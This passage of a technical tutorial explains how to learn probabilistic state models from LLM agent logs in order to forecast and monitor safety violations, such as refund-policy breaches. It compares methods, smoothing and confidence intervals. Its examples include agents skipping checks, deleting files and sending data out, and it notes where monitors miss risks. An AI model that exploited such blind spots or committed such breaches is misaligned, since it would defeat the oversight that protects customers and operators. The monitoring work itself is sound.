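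Three bits give eight combinations, and ProbGuard removes those that cannot occur. If the clock counts minutes outside the kitchen and restarts when the agent returns, it can never be past the limit while the agent is in the kitchen. This eliminates two combinations and leaves six.

A domain expert also writes a function that marks transitions as possible or impossible. In ProbGuard's driving application, a car that has collided cannot reach its destination. In the kitchen example, if each step takes a minute, the agent cannot be at the stove in one step and have been away for ten minutes in the next. ProbGuard adds its small smoothing constant only to the counts of possible transitions. The transition probabilities are then calculated from the counts. In the kitchen example, 31 of the 184 transitions out of "stove off, agent in kitchen" led to the stove being on, a probability of 16.85%.

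This procedure ensures that the states can express the rule, but not that they satisfy the merging criterion. For the refund agent, a rule against breaches would supply "policy checked", "refund paid" and "refund allowed by the policy". Those are enough to define A, B and the two endings, but they omit order size. Wang and colleagues name an incomplete or overly coarse abstraction as a main threat to their results, and their statistical guarantees do not cover it.

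Predicates can also record past events. Baheri and Wei built a file-system sandbox in which an agent can read, change permissions, write, delete and send. Their state records whether the agent is in the protected directory, whether it has write permission, whether it has confirmation for the change, and whether it has ever issued a destructive call. The last predicate stays true once it becomes true, so the state can represent a harm that takes two steps, such as deleting files and then sending data out.

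As a check, they removed the confirmation predicate and tested whether the next state still depended on the previous state, given the current state and action. It did in 4 of the 7 state-action pairs with enough data, compared with none of 15 when all the predicates were in place. A test like this can reveal a missing predicate, but passing it doesn't prove that the list is complete.

Some details can go into the action instead of the state. Baheri and Wei allow subdividing a tool call by its arguments, so that deleting a protected file and deleting a temporary one count as different actions. This works for arguments that the agent chooses, but it would be a mistake for order size, which the customer chooses. If "refund a small order" and "refund a large order" were two actions available in state A, the worst policy would always pick the large order, and the maximum breach probability would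 be 0.70 for every customer.

### Deadlines

The stove example's third bit breaks the merging criterion. An agent that left the kitchen one minute ago and one that left nine minutes ago both have the vector (1, 0, 0), but the second is much closer to a violation.

For traffic laws, Wang and colleagues solve this problem by putting the remaining time into the state. The laws have the form "whenever a trigger occurs, a response must follow within K steps". A small automaton, the monitor, runs alongside the chain and starts in an idle state. A trigger without a response sends it to wait(K). Each further step without a response lowers the count by one, and a response returns the monitor to idle. If the count is zero and a further step brings no response, the monitor enters an absorbing violation state. The full state is the pair of the chain's state and the monitor's state, and the chance of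 missing the deadline is an ordinary reachability probability.

The monitor has K + 3 states: idle, violation and the K + 1 counts. For example, one law requires a car to start moving within ten seconds once the light is green and the way is clear. The driving software works in steps of a tenth of a second, so K is 100 and the monitor has 103 states. The law's four predicates give 16 bit vectors, so there are up to 16 × 103 = 1,648 pairs of a bit vector and a monitor state.

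Most of the pairs are often impossible. With one-minute steps, the stove rule has K = 10 and a monitor with 13 states. Stove and location have four combinations, which make 52 pairs with the monitor's states. But the countdown runs only while the stove is on and the agent is away, which leaves three idle states, eleven counts and one violation state, or 15 in all. Shortening the steps to one second would raise the total to 605.

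These extra states need no extra data, because the monitor is deterministic and every countdown state uses the same estimated probabilities. Suppose an absent agent returns or turns off the stove with probability 0.2 in each minute. The chance that the absence ends in a violation is then 0.8^(i + 1) at wait(i), which is 8.6% at the start of the countdown and 80% at the end. This assumes the agent is as likely to return in the tenth minute as in the first. If the harness sends reminders as the deadline approaches, the assumption fails, and the model-builder has to estimate eleven return probabilities instead of one from the same data.

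### How many predicates to use

Writing an abstraction takes little work at first. ProbGuard needs a function that turns observations into bits, a function for the possible transitions, and a safety rule. Wang and colleagues report about 200 lines of Python for household agents and 250 for driving. But Koohestani and colleagues object that hand-written rules are sensitive to changes in an agent's tools and memory format, and need updating as the agent evolves.

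A model-builder can get ideas for what to include in a state from what agents need to remember. In *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026) searched for small programs that could replace an agent's full history in text-based household and science tasks. For finding an object and putting it somewhere, the resulting state held the agent's location, the places it had searched, the target's location, whether the agent was carrying the object and the phase of the task. Across the tasks, they sorted the fields into eight groups. Hiding any one of seven of these groups significantly lowered the success rate, by up to 36.1 percentage points.

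However, their criterion is looser than the one for merging, because the search accepted any state that kept the success rate at or above 90% of the full-history agent's, even if the agent then acted differently. A state that meets this criterion may therefore be too coarse for forecasting.

Adding every predicate that might matter is also impractical, because each one can double the number of states. Ten predicates allow 1,024 combinations, while the 200 refund runs contain only 400 visits to A and B together. In *Abstraction Selection in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Kulesza and Singh (2015) use statistical hypothesis tests to choose between candidate abstractions when data is limited. Dhodapkar and Pishori found that roughly 200 traces were enough for a stable chain over their five levels, and expected more traces to help mainly with the 60-state version.

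In the refund example, even one split makes the estimated breach rates more sensitive to single cases. One more breach among the 50 unchecked refunds would move the pooled rate by 2 percentage points, but one more among the 10 large orders would move their rate by 10. If order size were irrelevant, the 10 large orders would include seven or more of the 20 breaches about 3.6% of the time, so the result is fair evidence of a real difference if the predicate was chosen in advance. But a model-builder who tries 20 irrelevant predicates, each splitting the refunds 40 to 10, has about an even chance of finding at least one that looks as good. Baheri and Wei therefore recommend choosing predicates on one set of logs and certifying the risk on another.

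Accuracy at predicting the next state is a poor guide to choosing states. When Dhodapkar and Pishori removed data sensitivity from their state, accuracy rose from 74.0% to 80.9%. They attribute the rise to the close correlation between sensitive data and powerful tools. But coarser states are also easier to predict, and an abstraction that puts every situation into one state predicts the next state perfectly. *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns of this collapse in systems trained only to predict their own next state. Dhodapkar and Pishori kept data sensitivity because without it the model could not distinguish running code on public data from running code on credentials.

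A predicate doesn't have to split every state. Order size changes the result of an unchecked refund, but three breaches among 150 checked refunds are too few to tell us much about whether it matters after a check. Splitting only A gives three transient states instead of four and keeps all 150 checked refunds together for estimating the 2% breach rate.

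## Learning the states from the logs

A program can also choose the states, and four published methods do this for agents. Each merges situations for a different reason: the agent's last step was the same, the steps look alike, the agent tends to call the same tool next, or the runs continued in the same way. Only the fourth reason satisfies the rule for sharing a state, and checking it takes the most data.

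The refund agent can illustrate all four methods. One of its traces might be "find order, check policy (time-out), check policy (policy found), issue refund". Suppose that its 200 runs divide like this:

| Time-outs so far | Visits to A | Refund at once | Check times out | Check finds policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 40 | 40 | 120 |
| 1 | 40 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
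| Total | 250 | 50 | 50 | 150 |

### The last step as the state

In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho and colleagues use the agent's last step as its state. A rule turns each message in the log into a symbol called an activity, such as the name of the tool. The program then puts all the runs into a prefix tree, in which two runs share a path until their activities differ. If the refund agent's activities are its three tool names, every run begins at the node "find order". From there, 40 runs go to a "refund" node and 160 to a "check" node. A run whose first check times out may check again, which leads to another "check" node further down. Each node stands for one exact history of activities, but very few runs reach each of the deeper nodes.

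Next, the program merges all nodes that the same activity leads to and adds up their counts. The "check" nodes at every depth become one state with a loop back to itself. Finally, the program deletes any transition that occurs only once in all the logs, unless it is the only way out of its state. The resulting model has one state per activity, plus a start state.

Whether these are good states depends on how finely the activities are defined. Suppose the log records the outcome as a final symbol after each refund. All 200 runs pass through the single "refund" state, and 23 of them go on to a breach. The model therefore gives every live run a breach risk of 11.5%, whether or not the agent has checked the policy. Finer activities fix this. If the log separates "check: time-out" from "check: policy found", and "correct refund" from "refund in breach", then "check: policy found" is state B, with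 its risk of 2%, and "find order" and "check: time-out" together make up state A.

Most of the modelling decisions are therefore made in writing the rule that assigns activities, which a person has to do for each dataset. For the coding agent SWE-agent, Cho and colleagues grouped 175 raw commands into seven categories. For SWE-smith, another set of coding traces, the rule gives command-shell and file-editor outputs the same symbol, so the state after an output does not record which tool produced it.

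Deleting one-off transitions makes sense in a model of typical behaviour, but it is dangerous in a model of risk. If only one of the 150 checked refunds had breached the policy, the program would have deleted that transition, and B's estimated breach risk would have been zero.

Cho and colleagues applied the method to twelve public datasets of 184 to 8,337 traces each, covering coding, web browsing, desktop use and customer service. The automata had 7 to 43 states, and each took less than a second to build. Their replay fitness, the share of a trace's steps that the automaton can follow, was at least 0.997 on traces not used to build them.

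The comparison with older algorithms is less informative than it looks, because RPNI needs negative examples, which are sequences that the target automaton must reject, and agent logs contain none. Cho and colleagues ran RPNI without them and stopped the merging after 120 seconds, a limit it reached on most datasets. It produced between 382 and 63,897 states and, on one dataset, followed only 49% of the steps in held-out traces. EDSM, a related algorithm also run without negative examples, merged everything into one state that accepts any sequence. This gave it perfect replay fitness, which shows that the score means little by itself. Alergia is a fairer comparison because it does not need negative examples. It matched the newer method's fitness with 1.0 to 6.0 times as many states.

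The lack of negative examples also limits what any method can learn. Gold (1967) proved that if the target could be any finite automaton, no learner that sees only sequences the target can produce is guaranteed to settle on the right set of possible sequences. For example, the refund logs contain runs with up to three time-outs, but the harness may give up after three or may have no limit. If a learner guesses that there is no limit, no log can contradict it, even if it is wrong. If it guesses that the limit is the largest number seen so far, and there is no limit, it will have to keep raising its guess forever. Merging by last activity amounts to guessing "no limit" every time, because it turns each repeated activity into a loop. Cho and colleagues therefore claim to recover only which activities have followed which in the logs, not the process that generated them.

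A bigram model, the simplest kind of sequence predictor, is a table of which activities follow which, and how often. On all twelve datasets, the automaton predicted the next step as well as a bigram model, to within 0.0009 bits of average surprise. (The surprise at a step is −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave that step.) The method therefore discovers no hidden structure, but it is a strong baseline that takes little compute. Averaged over five datasets, knowing the last activity reduced the surprise from 2.44 bits to 0.93, and the best predictor with a longer memory reached 0.73.

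How much a one-step memory loses depends on the agent. For SWE-agent, the uncertainty about the next activity is 2.16 bits with no context, 1.06 given the last activity, 0.80 given the last two and 0.79 given the last three. Knowing the second-to-last activity as well as the last removes about a quarter of the remaining uncertainty, but the merge discards that information. A short memory also makes omissions, such as a skipped policy check in a shop, hard to detect. When Cho and colleagues deleted single steps from traces of a telecom support agent, the automaton could still follow 39% of the altered traces from start to finish.

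The number of states was the same for five random divisions of the data, because the construction gives the same count for any sample that contains every activity. Rare transitions can still appear in some samples and not in others.

### Grouping steps that look alike

TraceToChain, the pipeline in Tran-Truong and Le's *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, represents each step as a list of numbers, called features, and groups steps with similar features. The features can come from rules (tool type, error code, whether the step is a retry) or from a language model that encodes the agent's written reasoning. In the refund trace, the two policy checks share a tool type but differ in their error code.

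The grouping uses Ward linkage. Every step starts as its own cluster, and the program repeatedly joins the two clusters whose union increases the spread within clusters the least. Joining clusters with n₁ and n₂ members and centres c₁ and c₂ increases the total squared distance to the centres by

n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂) × ‖c₁ − c₂‖².

To decide how many clusters to use, the program computes a silhouette score for each step. The score is (b − a)/max(a, b), where a is the step's average distance to the other steps in its cluster and b is its average distance to the steps in the nearest other cluster. A score near 1 means the step is well inside its cluster, and a score near 0 means it is on the border between two clusters. The program chooses the number of clusters that gives the highest average score.

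This procedure doesn't use what happened next, so a well-separated cluster may be a poor state. Suppose we cluster four moments at which the refund agent is about to act, using the order's price in dollars and whether the agent has checked the policy (0 or 1). Two orders cost $20 and two cost $220, and the agent has checked the policy for one order at each price. The prices differ by 200 and the policy flag by only 1, so the clusters separate the $20 orders from the $220 orders, with a silhouette score of 0.995. Each cluster therefore mixes checked and unchecked cases, although the breach risk in the logs is 2% for checked cases and 40% for unchecked ones.

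If the same log records prices in thousands of dollars, they differ by only 0.2. Clustering then separates checked orders from unchecked ones. These are the better states, but the silhouette score drops to 0.80. Rescaling every feature to the same spread is a common remedy, but here it makes the two groupings tie, because the distances between data points don't show which feature matters for breaches.

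Rule-based features can also make the clustering redundant. Tran-Truong and Le list 18 clusters for three agent designs, and each cluster contains only one type of step, such as planning, calling a tool or retrying. The features already recorded those types, so the clustering only relabelled the last activity. Features from a language model might reveal something new, but we would again have to decide which differences matter.

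The published test of the pipeline does not settle that question, because it makes the clusters easy to find. Tran-Truong and Le generated 400 runs for each of seven simulated agents from a known Markov chain and fitted a model to half of them. The predicted chance of success within a given number of steps was off by at most 0.053 on the other half. Each simulated step had a feature vector with a 1 for its type and 0 elsewhere, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.08. Without the noise, the vectors for two different types are 1.41 apart, more than 17 times that standard deviation. Tran-Truong and Le leave recorded runs from benchmarks such as τ-bench to future work, because nobody has yet established suitable features for their steps.

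The clustering always gives the same result for the same logs and settings, provided there is a rule for breaking ties. New logs can still change the number of clusters or move their boundaries. When Tran-Truong and Le repeated the fit on resampled runs, clustering afresh each time gave wider uncertainty ranges than keeping the original clusters fixed. Their pipeline also tests the fitted chain and can reject it, which offers some protection against bad clusters.

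### Splitting on what predicts the next tool

TriCEGAR (Koohestani et al.) uses the logged variables to predict the agent's next tool call. All situations start in one group. The program tries many yes-or-no questions, such as "is the number of time-outs above 1?", "has the agent checked the policy?" or "is the list of changed files empty?". It splits the group by the question that most reduces uncertainty about the next tool, then repeats this for each part. The final groups are the states.

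The measure of uncertainty is entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the possible next tools, and the reduction is the information gain. The refund agent chose a tool 400 times after finding the order: 250 times in A, where it checked 200 times and refunded 50 times, and 150 times in B, where it always refunded. That makes 200 checks and 200 refunds, so the entropy is 1 bit. Splitting by "policy checked" leaves 0.722 bits in A and none in B. The gain is

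1 − (250/400 × 0.722 + 150/400 × 0) = 0.549 bits.

Splitting A by time-outs gives no gain, because the agent refunds immediately on 20% of visits both before the first time-out (40 of 200) and after it (10 of 50). The program stops splitting when the best gain falls below a set threshold, so here it finds A and B on its own.

However, the tree chooses splits that help predict the next tool, so it can miss features that affect harm. Unchecked refunds breached the policy in 13 of 40 cases for small orders and 7 of 10 for large ones. If 200 of the visits to A involved small orders and 50 involved large ones, the agent skipped the check on 20% of visits in both groups. Order size then has zero information gain, so the tree does not split on it, even though a large order more than doubles the risk of a breach when the check is skipped. The tree may also split on a feature that has no effect on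 breaches. For example, if the agent calls a translation tool whenever a customer writes in French, the tree may split on language and spread the data more thinly.

Koohestani and colleagues have the program predict the next tool because every log contains it and it needs no labelling. They mention that the program could instead predict whether the run eventually violates the property of interest. Among the 50 unchecked refunds, order size gives an information gain of 0.067 bits about the breach, so a tree trained on outcomes could split on order size. Training on outcomes requires reliable labels and enough failures to learn from, and the refund logs contain only 23 failures.

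The tree also depends on the size of the log. Information gain is never negative, so in a small log even an irrelevant variable will seem to help a little. The threshold is meant to prevent such splits, and Koohestani and colleagues also suggest limiting the tree's depth and validating it on held-out traces. Their procedure uses each variable only once along a branch, so after separating runs with no time-outs from the rest, it cannot separate runs with one time-out from runs with three.

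The second half of the design corrects the tree when it has merged too much. The program gives the MDP and a required property to a model checker. If the property fails, the model checker returns a counterexample, a path through the model that leads to the violation. If no logged run followed this path, the program treats it as a product of the merging, finds the first point where it departs from the logged runs, and splits the state there.

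Suppose a log contains two runs. In one, the agent checks the policy and pays a correct refund. In the other, it pays a refund without checking and breaches the policy. If the tree puts the moments before and after the check into one state, the model contains a path on which the agent checks the policy and still breaches it. Neither run followed that path, so the program splits the state, and "policy checked" is the obvious question to split it by.

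In the full set of 200 runs, three did breach the policy after a successful check, so a path that is missing from a small log may be rare rather than impossible. Koohestani and colleagues say that their test relies on the evidence in the logs and guarantees nothing about behaviour that the logs do not contain. A single path is rarely enough to show that a probability is too high, so the counterexample is usually a set of paths, and the program has to work out which states contribute most to it.

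Koohestani and colleagues had designed this refinement loop but not implemented it when they published TriCEGAR in January 2026. Their prototype learns only the first tree and rebuilds it periodically as new logs arrive. In a trial with a simple file-handling agent, it raised many false alarms about the balance of reads and writes. They suspected that some states were too general and expected refinement to help, but could not yet test this.

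### Labels from a language model, states from observed futures

*ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to name the steps and a statistical algorithm to find the states. The agent it studies tests the security of deliberately vulnerable computers. The agent's commands and their outputs are free text, so exact repeats are rare.

The labelling has three stages. A language model first reads the runs and proposes categories for the agent's actions and for their results. Each result category gives the result's value and what it concerns. The model then merges categories that mean the same thing. Finally, it labels every step of each run with one action category and one result category from the merged list. For the refund agent, the first policy check might become "check policy / error, policy" and the second "check policy / found, policy".

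Alergia, which Carrasco and Oncina introduced in 1994, turns the labelled runs into a Markov chain. It builds a prefix tree with counts, like the one for the last-activity method, but merges nodes only if their futures look alike. It starts with the root as the only accepted state. It then takes a node directly below an accepted state and compares it with every accepted state. If it finds a match, it merges the two nodes and everything below them. Otherwise, the node becomes an accepted state. The program repeats this until no nodes are left to compare, then converts the counts to probabilities.

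Two nodes match if they carry the same label, if every possible next label follows them about equally often, and if the nodes below them also match, pair by pair. "About equally often" means that

|f₁/n₁ − f₂/n₂| ≤ √(½ ln(2/ε)) × (1/√n₁ + 1/√n₂),

where the next label followed on f₁ of the n₁ visits to one node and f₂ of the n₂ visits to the other. The right-hand side, a Hoeffding bound, is the gap that chance could plausibly produce. It shrinks as the counts grow, and a smaller ε makes it wider and leads to more merging.

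This test can recover history that the labels leave out. With tool names as labels and the outcome as a final symbol, the last-activity method had only one "refund" state, with a breach risk of 11.5%. In the prefix tree, the "refund" node directly after "find order" has 40 visits. Suppose that 16 of them led to a breach. The "refund" node that follows one successful check has 120 visits, of which 2 led to a breach. These 120 runs share a node only if time-outs have their own label. The two breach rates differ by 0.383, which exceeds the bound of 0.339 for ε = 0.05, so Alergia keeps two "refund" states that distinguish runs in which the agent checked first from runs in which it did not.

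Alergia also compares the nodes that follow each pair, so the model can remember an earlier event that affects behaviour only several steps later. If the agent always wrote a note to the customer before paying, the two "note" nodes would have the same next step, but Alergia would still separate them because the refunds after them turn out differently. Nodes deeper in the tree have less data, so differences that appear many steps later are hard to detect.

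The result depends heavily on ε. At 0.005, the value that Cho and colleagues used, the bound in the refund example rises to 0.432, and Alergia merges the two nodes. The number of states also depends on the size of the log, because Alergia merges nodes unless it has evidence that they differ. A small log gives few states per label, and a large one may give many. On 7,735 traces of agents operating mobile phones, Alergia produced 24 states where the last-activity method produced 7. Cho and colleagues see the extra states as a drawback because each has fewer visits, and they found that failure prediction worked better with their own states on eight of nine datasets. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues use Alergia because it can find hidden states. Both can be right, since a difference in history may be real but take more data to estimate than the log contains.

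Gold's theorem is less of an obstacle here because Alergia learns from how often each sequence appears, which the theorem makes no assumption about. In the refund logs, a visit to A ends in a time-out 20% of the time. Without a limit on retries, four time-outs in a row should occur in about 0.16% of runs. A log of 200 runs should contain only 0.3 such runs on average, so finding none is almost no evidence of a limit. Finding none in 5,000 runs would be good evidence, because about eight would be expected. *Learning deterministic probabilistic automata from a model checking perspective* (2016) proves convergence for this kind of learning, but only with unlimited data, which gives little assurance about a model learned from a few hundred runs.

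### IOAlergia for decision processes

*Learning Markov Decision Processes for Model Checking* (Mao, Chen et al., 2012) adapts Alergia to learn MDPs. The adapted algorithm, IOAlergia, records the agent's action separately from the result and compares results only between cases with the same action. How often the agent chooses each action no longer affects which states are merged, so IOAlergia finds states that are detailed enough for an MDP but perhaps not for a chain. If the only change after three time-outs were that the refund agent skipped the check more often, Alergia would eventually split state A, but IOAlergia would not.

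Mao and colleagues assume that whatever chooses the actions keeps trying every action in every state, which agents do not do. After a successful check the refund agent always refunds, so its logs contain no information about a second check. IOAlergia treats missing evidence as agreement, so it may merge two states that differ only in the results of actions the agent never took there.

IOAlergia also assumes that the current state, the action and the observed result determine the next state. This assumption fails if two hidden conditions can follow the same result, as when a payment tool reports "accepted" for both valid and invalid refunds. In that case, according to *Active Learning of Markov Decision Processes using Baum-Welch algorithm (Extended)* (2021), IOAlergia learns only an approximation, often with more states than the true model. On a small grid world that met the assumption, IOAlergia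 still learned a ten-state model that could not generate some of the observations.

With enough suitable data, the method finds the right model. Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues note in *Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability Guided by Learned Environment Models* (2022) that IOAlergia converges to the true MDP, up to the names of the states, if ε depends on the amount of data in the right way. The amount of data needed can be large. In one experiment in *L\*-Based Learning of Markov Decision Processes (Extended Version)* (2019), IOAlergia learned a model of a slot machine from 3,036,332 traces.

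### What 20 runs can support

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues recorded 20 runs on each of 12 machines, with at most 20 turns per run, and learned a separate chain for each machine. One chain had 57 states and another had 41. Twenty runs contain at most 400 turns, so the 57 states averaged at most about seven visits each, and many must have had fewer.

With so few visits, Alergia can hardly detect when the next step depends on earlier steps that the current label doesn't show. If the 20 runs divide evenly between two branches, then with ε = 0.05 the frequency of a next step has to differ by at least 86 percentage points for Alergia to keep the two nodes apart. With ε = 0.005 the bound is above 1, so no difference is large enough. Most of the 57 states therefore probably come from the variety of labels that the language model assigned, not from dependence on earlier steps that Alergia detected.

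The logs may also miss whole branches. A course of action that the agent takes in 5% of runs has a 36% chance of not appearing in 20 runs. For one machine, every path in the learned chain ended in success. This doesn't show that the agent always succeeds, because an agent that fails 14% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding in all 20 runs.

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues mainly wanted to show the most common routes, and twenty runs are enough for that. They reduced the 57-state chain to 7 states by keeping only the shortest paths to success and removing loops. They also reduced the 41-state chain to 7 states, by keeping the most likely transitions from each state and merging groups of states that lead back to one another. They warn that this merging can hide an important step inside a group of exploratory ones. Summaries like these help a person understand how an agent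 usually works, and they don't require precise probabilities.

The labels are another source of uncertainty. If the language model labelled the same runs again, it might produce different categories or different boundaries between them, which would change the states before Alergia started. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues do not report repeating the labelling or testing on held-out runs. Labelling the same logs several times and comparing the predicted risks would be a simple check.

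Hindsight may also affect the labels, because the language model sees the whole run when it assigns them. It may label a result useful because of what the agent later did with it. A chain built from such labels would appear to predict outcomes better than it could during a live run. To follow live runs through a learned chain, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues had a smaller language model label each step as it happened, using the existing categories. Labelling the training runs in the same way would remove the hindsight.

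### Choosing a method

For a log the size of the refund agent's, combining the methods makes sense. A model-builder can put known conditions such as "policy checked" into the activities and use the last activity as the state. Running Alergia on the same symbols then shows whether any of these states needs splitting, and a decision tree trained on outcomes can reveal variables that the model-builder missed.

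| Method | Labels needed | Memory captured | Stability on re-running | Human effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last activity | None for the states | One step | Same logs give the same states; new logs add a state only for a new activity | Writing the rule that assigns activities |
| Clustering (TraceToChain) | None for the states; outcomes for the chain | Only what the features of a step record | Same logs and settings give the same states; new logs can change their number and boundaries | Choosing and scaling the features |
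| Decision tree (TriCEGAR) | None; the next tool call serves as the label | Whatever the logged variables record, such as a count of time-outs | Same logs and settings give the same states; new logs can change the splits | Choosing which variables to log, and the threshold |
| Language-model labels and Alergia (ATLAS) | A language model labels the steps; each run needs an outcome | Any earlier history that visibly changes what follows, given enough runs | The merging repeats exactly, but the labels may not | Writing prompts, reviewing the categories and choosing ε |

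## Estimating transition probabilities and counting the runs needed

With the states chosen, the model-builder has to turn counts into probabilities and decide how far to trust them. The simple division used for the refund chain gives the probabilities under which the log is most likely. Write c(s, s′) for the number of times that state s led to s′, and c(s) for the number of transitions out of s. Under a Markov chain, the probability of the log is a product with one factor P(s, s′) for each transition in it. The logarithm of that product is

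Σ c(s, s′) log P(s, s′), summed over all pairs of states.

The probabilities out of each state must add up to 1. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one successor to another gains nothing, which means that c(s, s′)/P(s, s′) has the same value for every successor of s. The probabilities are therefore proportional to the counts:

P(s, s′) = c(s, s′)/c(s).

In an MDP, each step contributes one factor for the agent's choice and another for the result. Maximising each separately gives

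σ(a | s) = c(s, a)/c(s) and P(s, a, s′) = c(s, a, s′)/c(s, a).

For the refund agent in state A, the two ratios are 0.8 for choosing a check and 0.75 for the check succeeding. If the agent never took a particular action in a state, as with a second policy check in state B, the second ratio is 0/0.

### Transitions that never occurred

A zero count in a well-visited state is a different problem. Suppose the payment tool can time out, which would leave the run in B, but this never happened in 150 visits. The systems described so far would give this transition different probabilities.

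TriCEGAR gives it zero. Koohestani and colleagues argue that a model without smoothing reflects only observed behaviour, which suits flagging unusual runs and checking whether the logs support a path in the model. The drawback is that a model checker reads zero as "impossible". If the only route to some failure passes through an unseen transition, the model puts the risk of that failure at exactly zero. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2016), in *Should We Learn Probabilistic Models for Model Checking?*, met this problem when they learned Markov chains of systems whose true probabilities they could calculate. On a communication protocol called brp, the events of interest were so rare that the learned models gave them a probability of 0. (Estimating the probability directly from sampled runs was just as ineffective.)

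TraceToChain, the pipeline in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, adds one to the count of every transition, seen or unseen. With m transient states and two endings, the estimate becomes

P(s, s′) = (c(s, s′) + 1)/(c(s) + m + 2).

In the refund chain, m is 2, so a payment time-out gets a probability of 1/154, or about 0.65%. A return from B to A gets the same probability, although nothing can undo a completed check.

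ProbGuard avoids this by smoothing only the transitions that a domain expert has marked as admissible. If state s has k admissible successors, each of them gets

P(s, s′) = (c(s, s′) + α)/(c(s) + kα),

and every other transition gets zero. ProbGuard sets α to 1. State B has three admissible successors (a correct refund, a breach and B itself), so a payment time-out gets 1/153.

| Treatment | Payment times out (B to B) | B back to A | Overall breach risk |
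|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing (TriCEGAR) | 0 | 0 | 11.5% |
| Add one everywhere (TraceToChain) | 1/154 | 1/154 | 12.3% |
| Add one to admissible transitions (ProbGuard) | 1/153 | 0 | 12.3% |

The two kinds of smoothing hardly differ here, but they differ a lot when there are many states and few visits. The largest chain that ATLAS learned from 20 runs had 57 states with about seven visits each. Adding one to every possible transition would add 57 imaginary transitions to the seven real ones from a typical state, so 89% of its outgoing probability would come from the imaginary ones. Adding one only to admissible transitions would lower this to 30% for a state with three admissible successors.

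The log contains little information about how likely the payment time-out is. If the true probability of a time-out is p, the chance of seeing no time-outs in 150 visits is (1 − p)¹⁵⁰, which drops below 5% only when p exceeds about 2%. Any value from 0 to about 2% is therefore compatible with the data. The estimate of 0.65% comes from the choice of α, and an α of 0.1 would have given 0.07%.

The list of admissible transitions is more valuable than the smoothing constant because it supplies information that no log contains. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a coin tossed forever. The chance of eventually getting heads is 1 if heads is possible and 0 otherwise, and we cannot tell which from any finite run of tails. Without a list of possible transitions, or a lower limit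 on their probabilities, no amount of data can guarantee an answer to a question with no time limit. The list also has to be right, because ProbGuard's formula gives an excluded transition a probability of zero even if the transition appears in the logs.

### Intervals for three breaches in 150 visits

The estimated 2% breach risk from B is based on three breaches, so it needs an interval. TraceToChain computes two kinds. One starts from the assumption that every set of probabilities for the successors of B is equally likely. After the counts come in, the probabilities follow a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of numbers that add up to 1. Its average is the add-one estimate. Any single probability in the set follows a Beta distribution. For a transition that occurred on c of n visits to a state with k possible successors, the distribution is

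Beta(c + 1, n − c + k − 1).

With c = 3, n = 150 and TraceToChain's four successors, this is Beta(4, 150), whose middle 95% runs from 0.7% to 5.6%.

The other kind of interval comes from the bootstrap. The program draws a sample of 200 runs at random from the log, with replacement, fits a new chain to them and repeats this many times. It draws whole runs because the steps within a run involve the same customer and the same order. About one sample in twenty contains none of the three runs that breached after a check, so the 95% interval for B starts at 0. It ends at about 4.7%. The bootstrap fails for transitions that don't appear in the log. A payment time-out is missing from the log, so it is missing from every sample, and its interval runs from 0 to 0.

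Neither method comes with a guarantee about how often its interval contains the true value. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *What Are the Odds?*, surveyed methods that do. Most work on estimating MDPs has used Hoeffding's inequality, which gives an interval of

c/n ± √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)),

where δ is the permitted chance of error. The width ignores the observed rate, so the interval is very wasteful when the rate is near 0 or 1. The Clopper–Pearson interval works from the exact binomial probabilities. It leaves out a rate only if, at that rate, a count as low as the observed one, or one as high, would have a chance of under δ/2. By combining better intervals with knowledge of the model's structure, Meggendorfer and colleagues cut the number of samples needed by up to a factor of 100.

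In the refund chain, an interval is easy to convert into one for the overall breach risk, because the equation from the first section simplifies to h(A) = 0.1 + 0.75 h(B).

| Method (95%) | Breach risk from B | Overall risk, if only B's is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Dirichlet posterior | 0.7% to 5.6% | 10.5% to 14.2% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.4% to 5.7% | 10.3% to 14.3% |
| Bootstrap | 0% to 4.7% | 10.0% to 13.5% |
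| Hoeffding | 0% to 13.1% | 10.0% to 19.8% |

The transition probabilities out of A are uncertain too. Refitting the whole chain on each bootstrap resample gives a range of about 7% to 16% for the overall risk, and resampling the 200 outcomes without any model gives the same range. Most of this uncertainty comes from A, since knowing B's risk exactly would narrow the range by less than a tenth.

The 95% interval for the probability of moving from one state to another is often wide. For the simulated agents in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, the typical interval was about 11 percentage points wide, and the widest was 34.

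### Interrupted runs and rarely visited states

The final visit of an interrupted run has no successor, so it should not count in c(s). Suppose 30 more runs stop just after a successful policy check. State B now has 180 visits but only 150 known successors, so the estimate remains 3/150. Dividing by 180 would lower the estimated breach risk to 1.7%, and the probabilities of leaving state B would sum to only 5/6.

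Leaving these visits out is safe if a step limit stopped the runs and the states are Markov, because the limit depends only on the number of steps already taken. If a supervisor stopped the runs because they looked suspicious, the breach share among the 180 visits could be anywhere from 3/180 (1.7%), if none of the stopped runs would have breached the policy, to 33/180 (18.3%), if all of them would have.

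A log with many runs may also contain few examples of a particular state or action. The 200 refund runs include 50 unchecked refunds, and only 10 of those were for large orders. The Clopper–Pearson interval for the breach rate is 26% to 55% for all unchecked refunds and 35% to 93% for those on large orders. The MDP's maximum breach probability of 40% is therefore much less certain than the chain's forecast of 11.5%.

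Collecting more ordinary runs fills such gaps slowly. If one run in a hundred reaches some state, 150 visits to it will take about 15,000 runs. Kueffner and colleagues distinguish between using a fixed data set, running a system from its initial state while choosing the actions, and sampling any state and action directly. Production logs are a fixed data set. With a test copy of the shop, the model-builder could start runs wherever data is scarce and force an action, for example an immediate refund on a large order. The results of forced actions would help estimate P(s, a, s′), but those actions must be left out of the counts for the policy σ, since the agent did not choose them.

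### How many runs a guarantee takes

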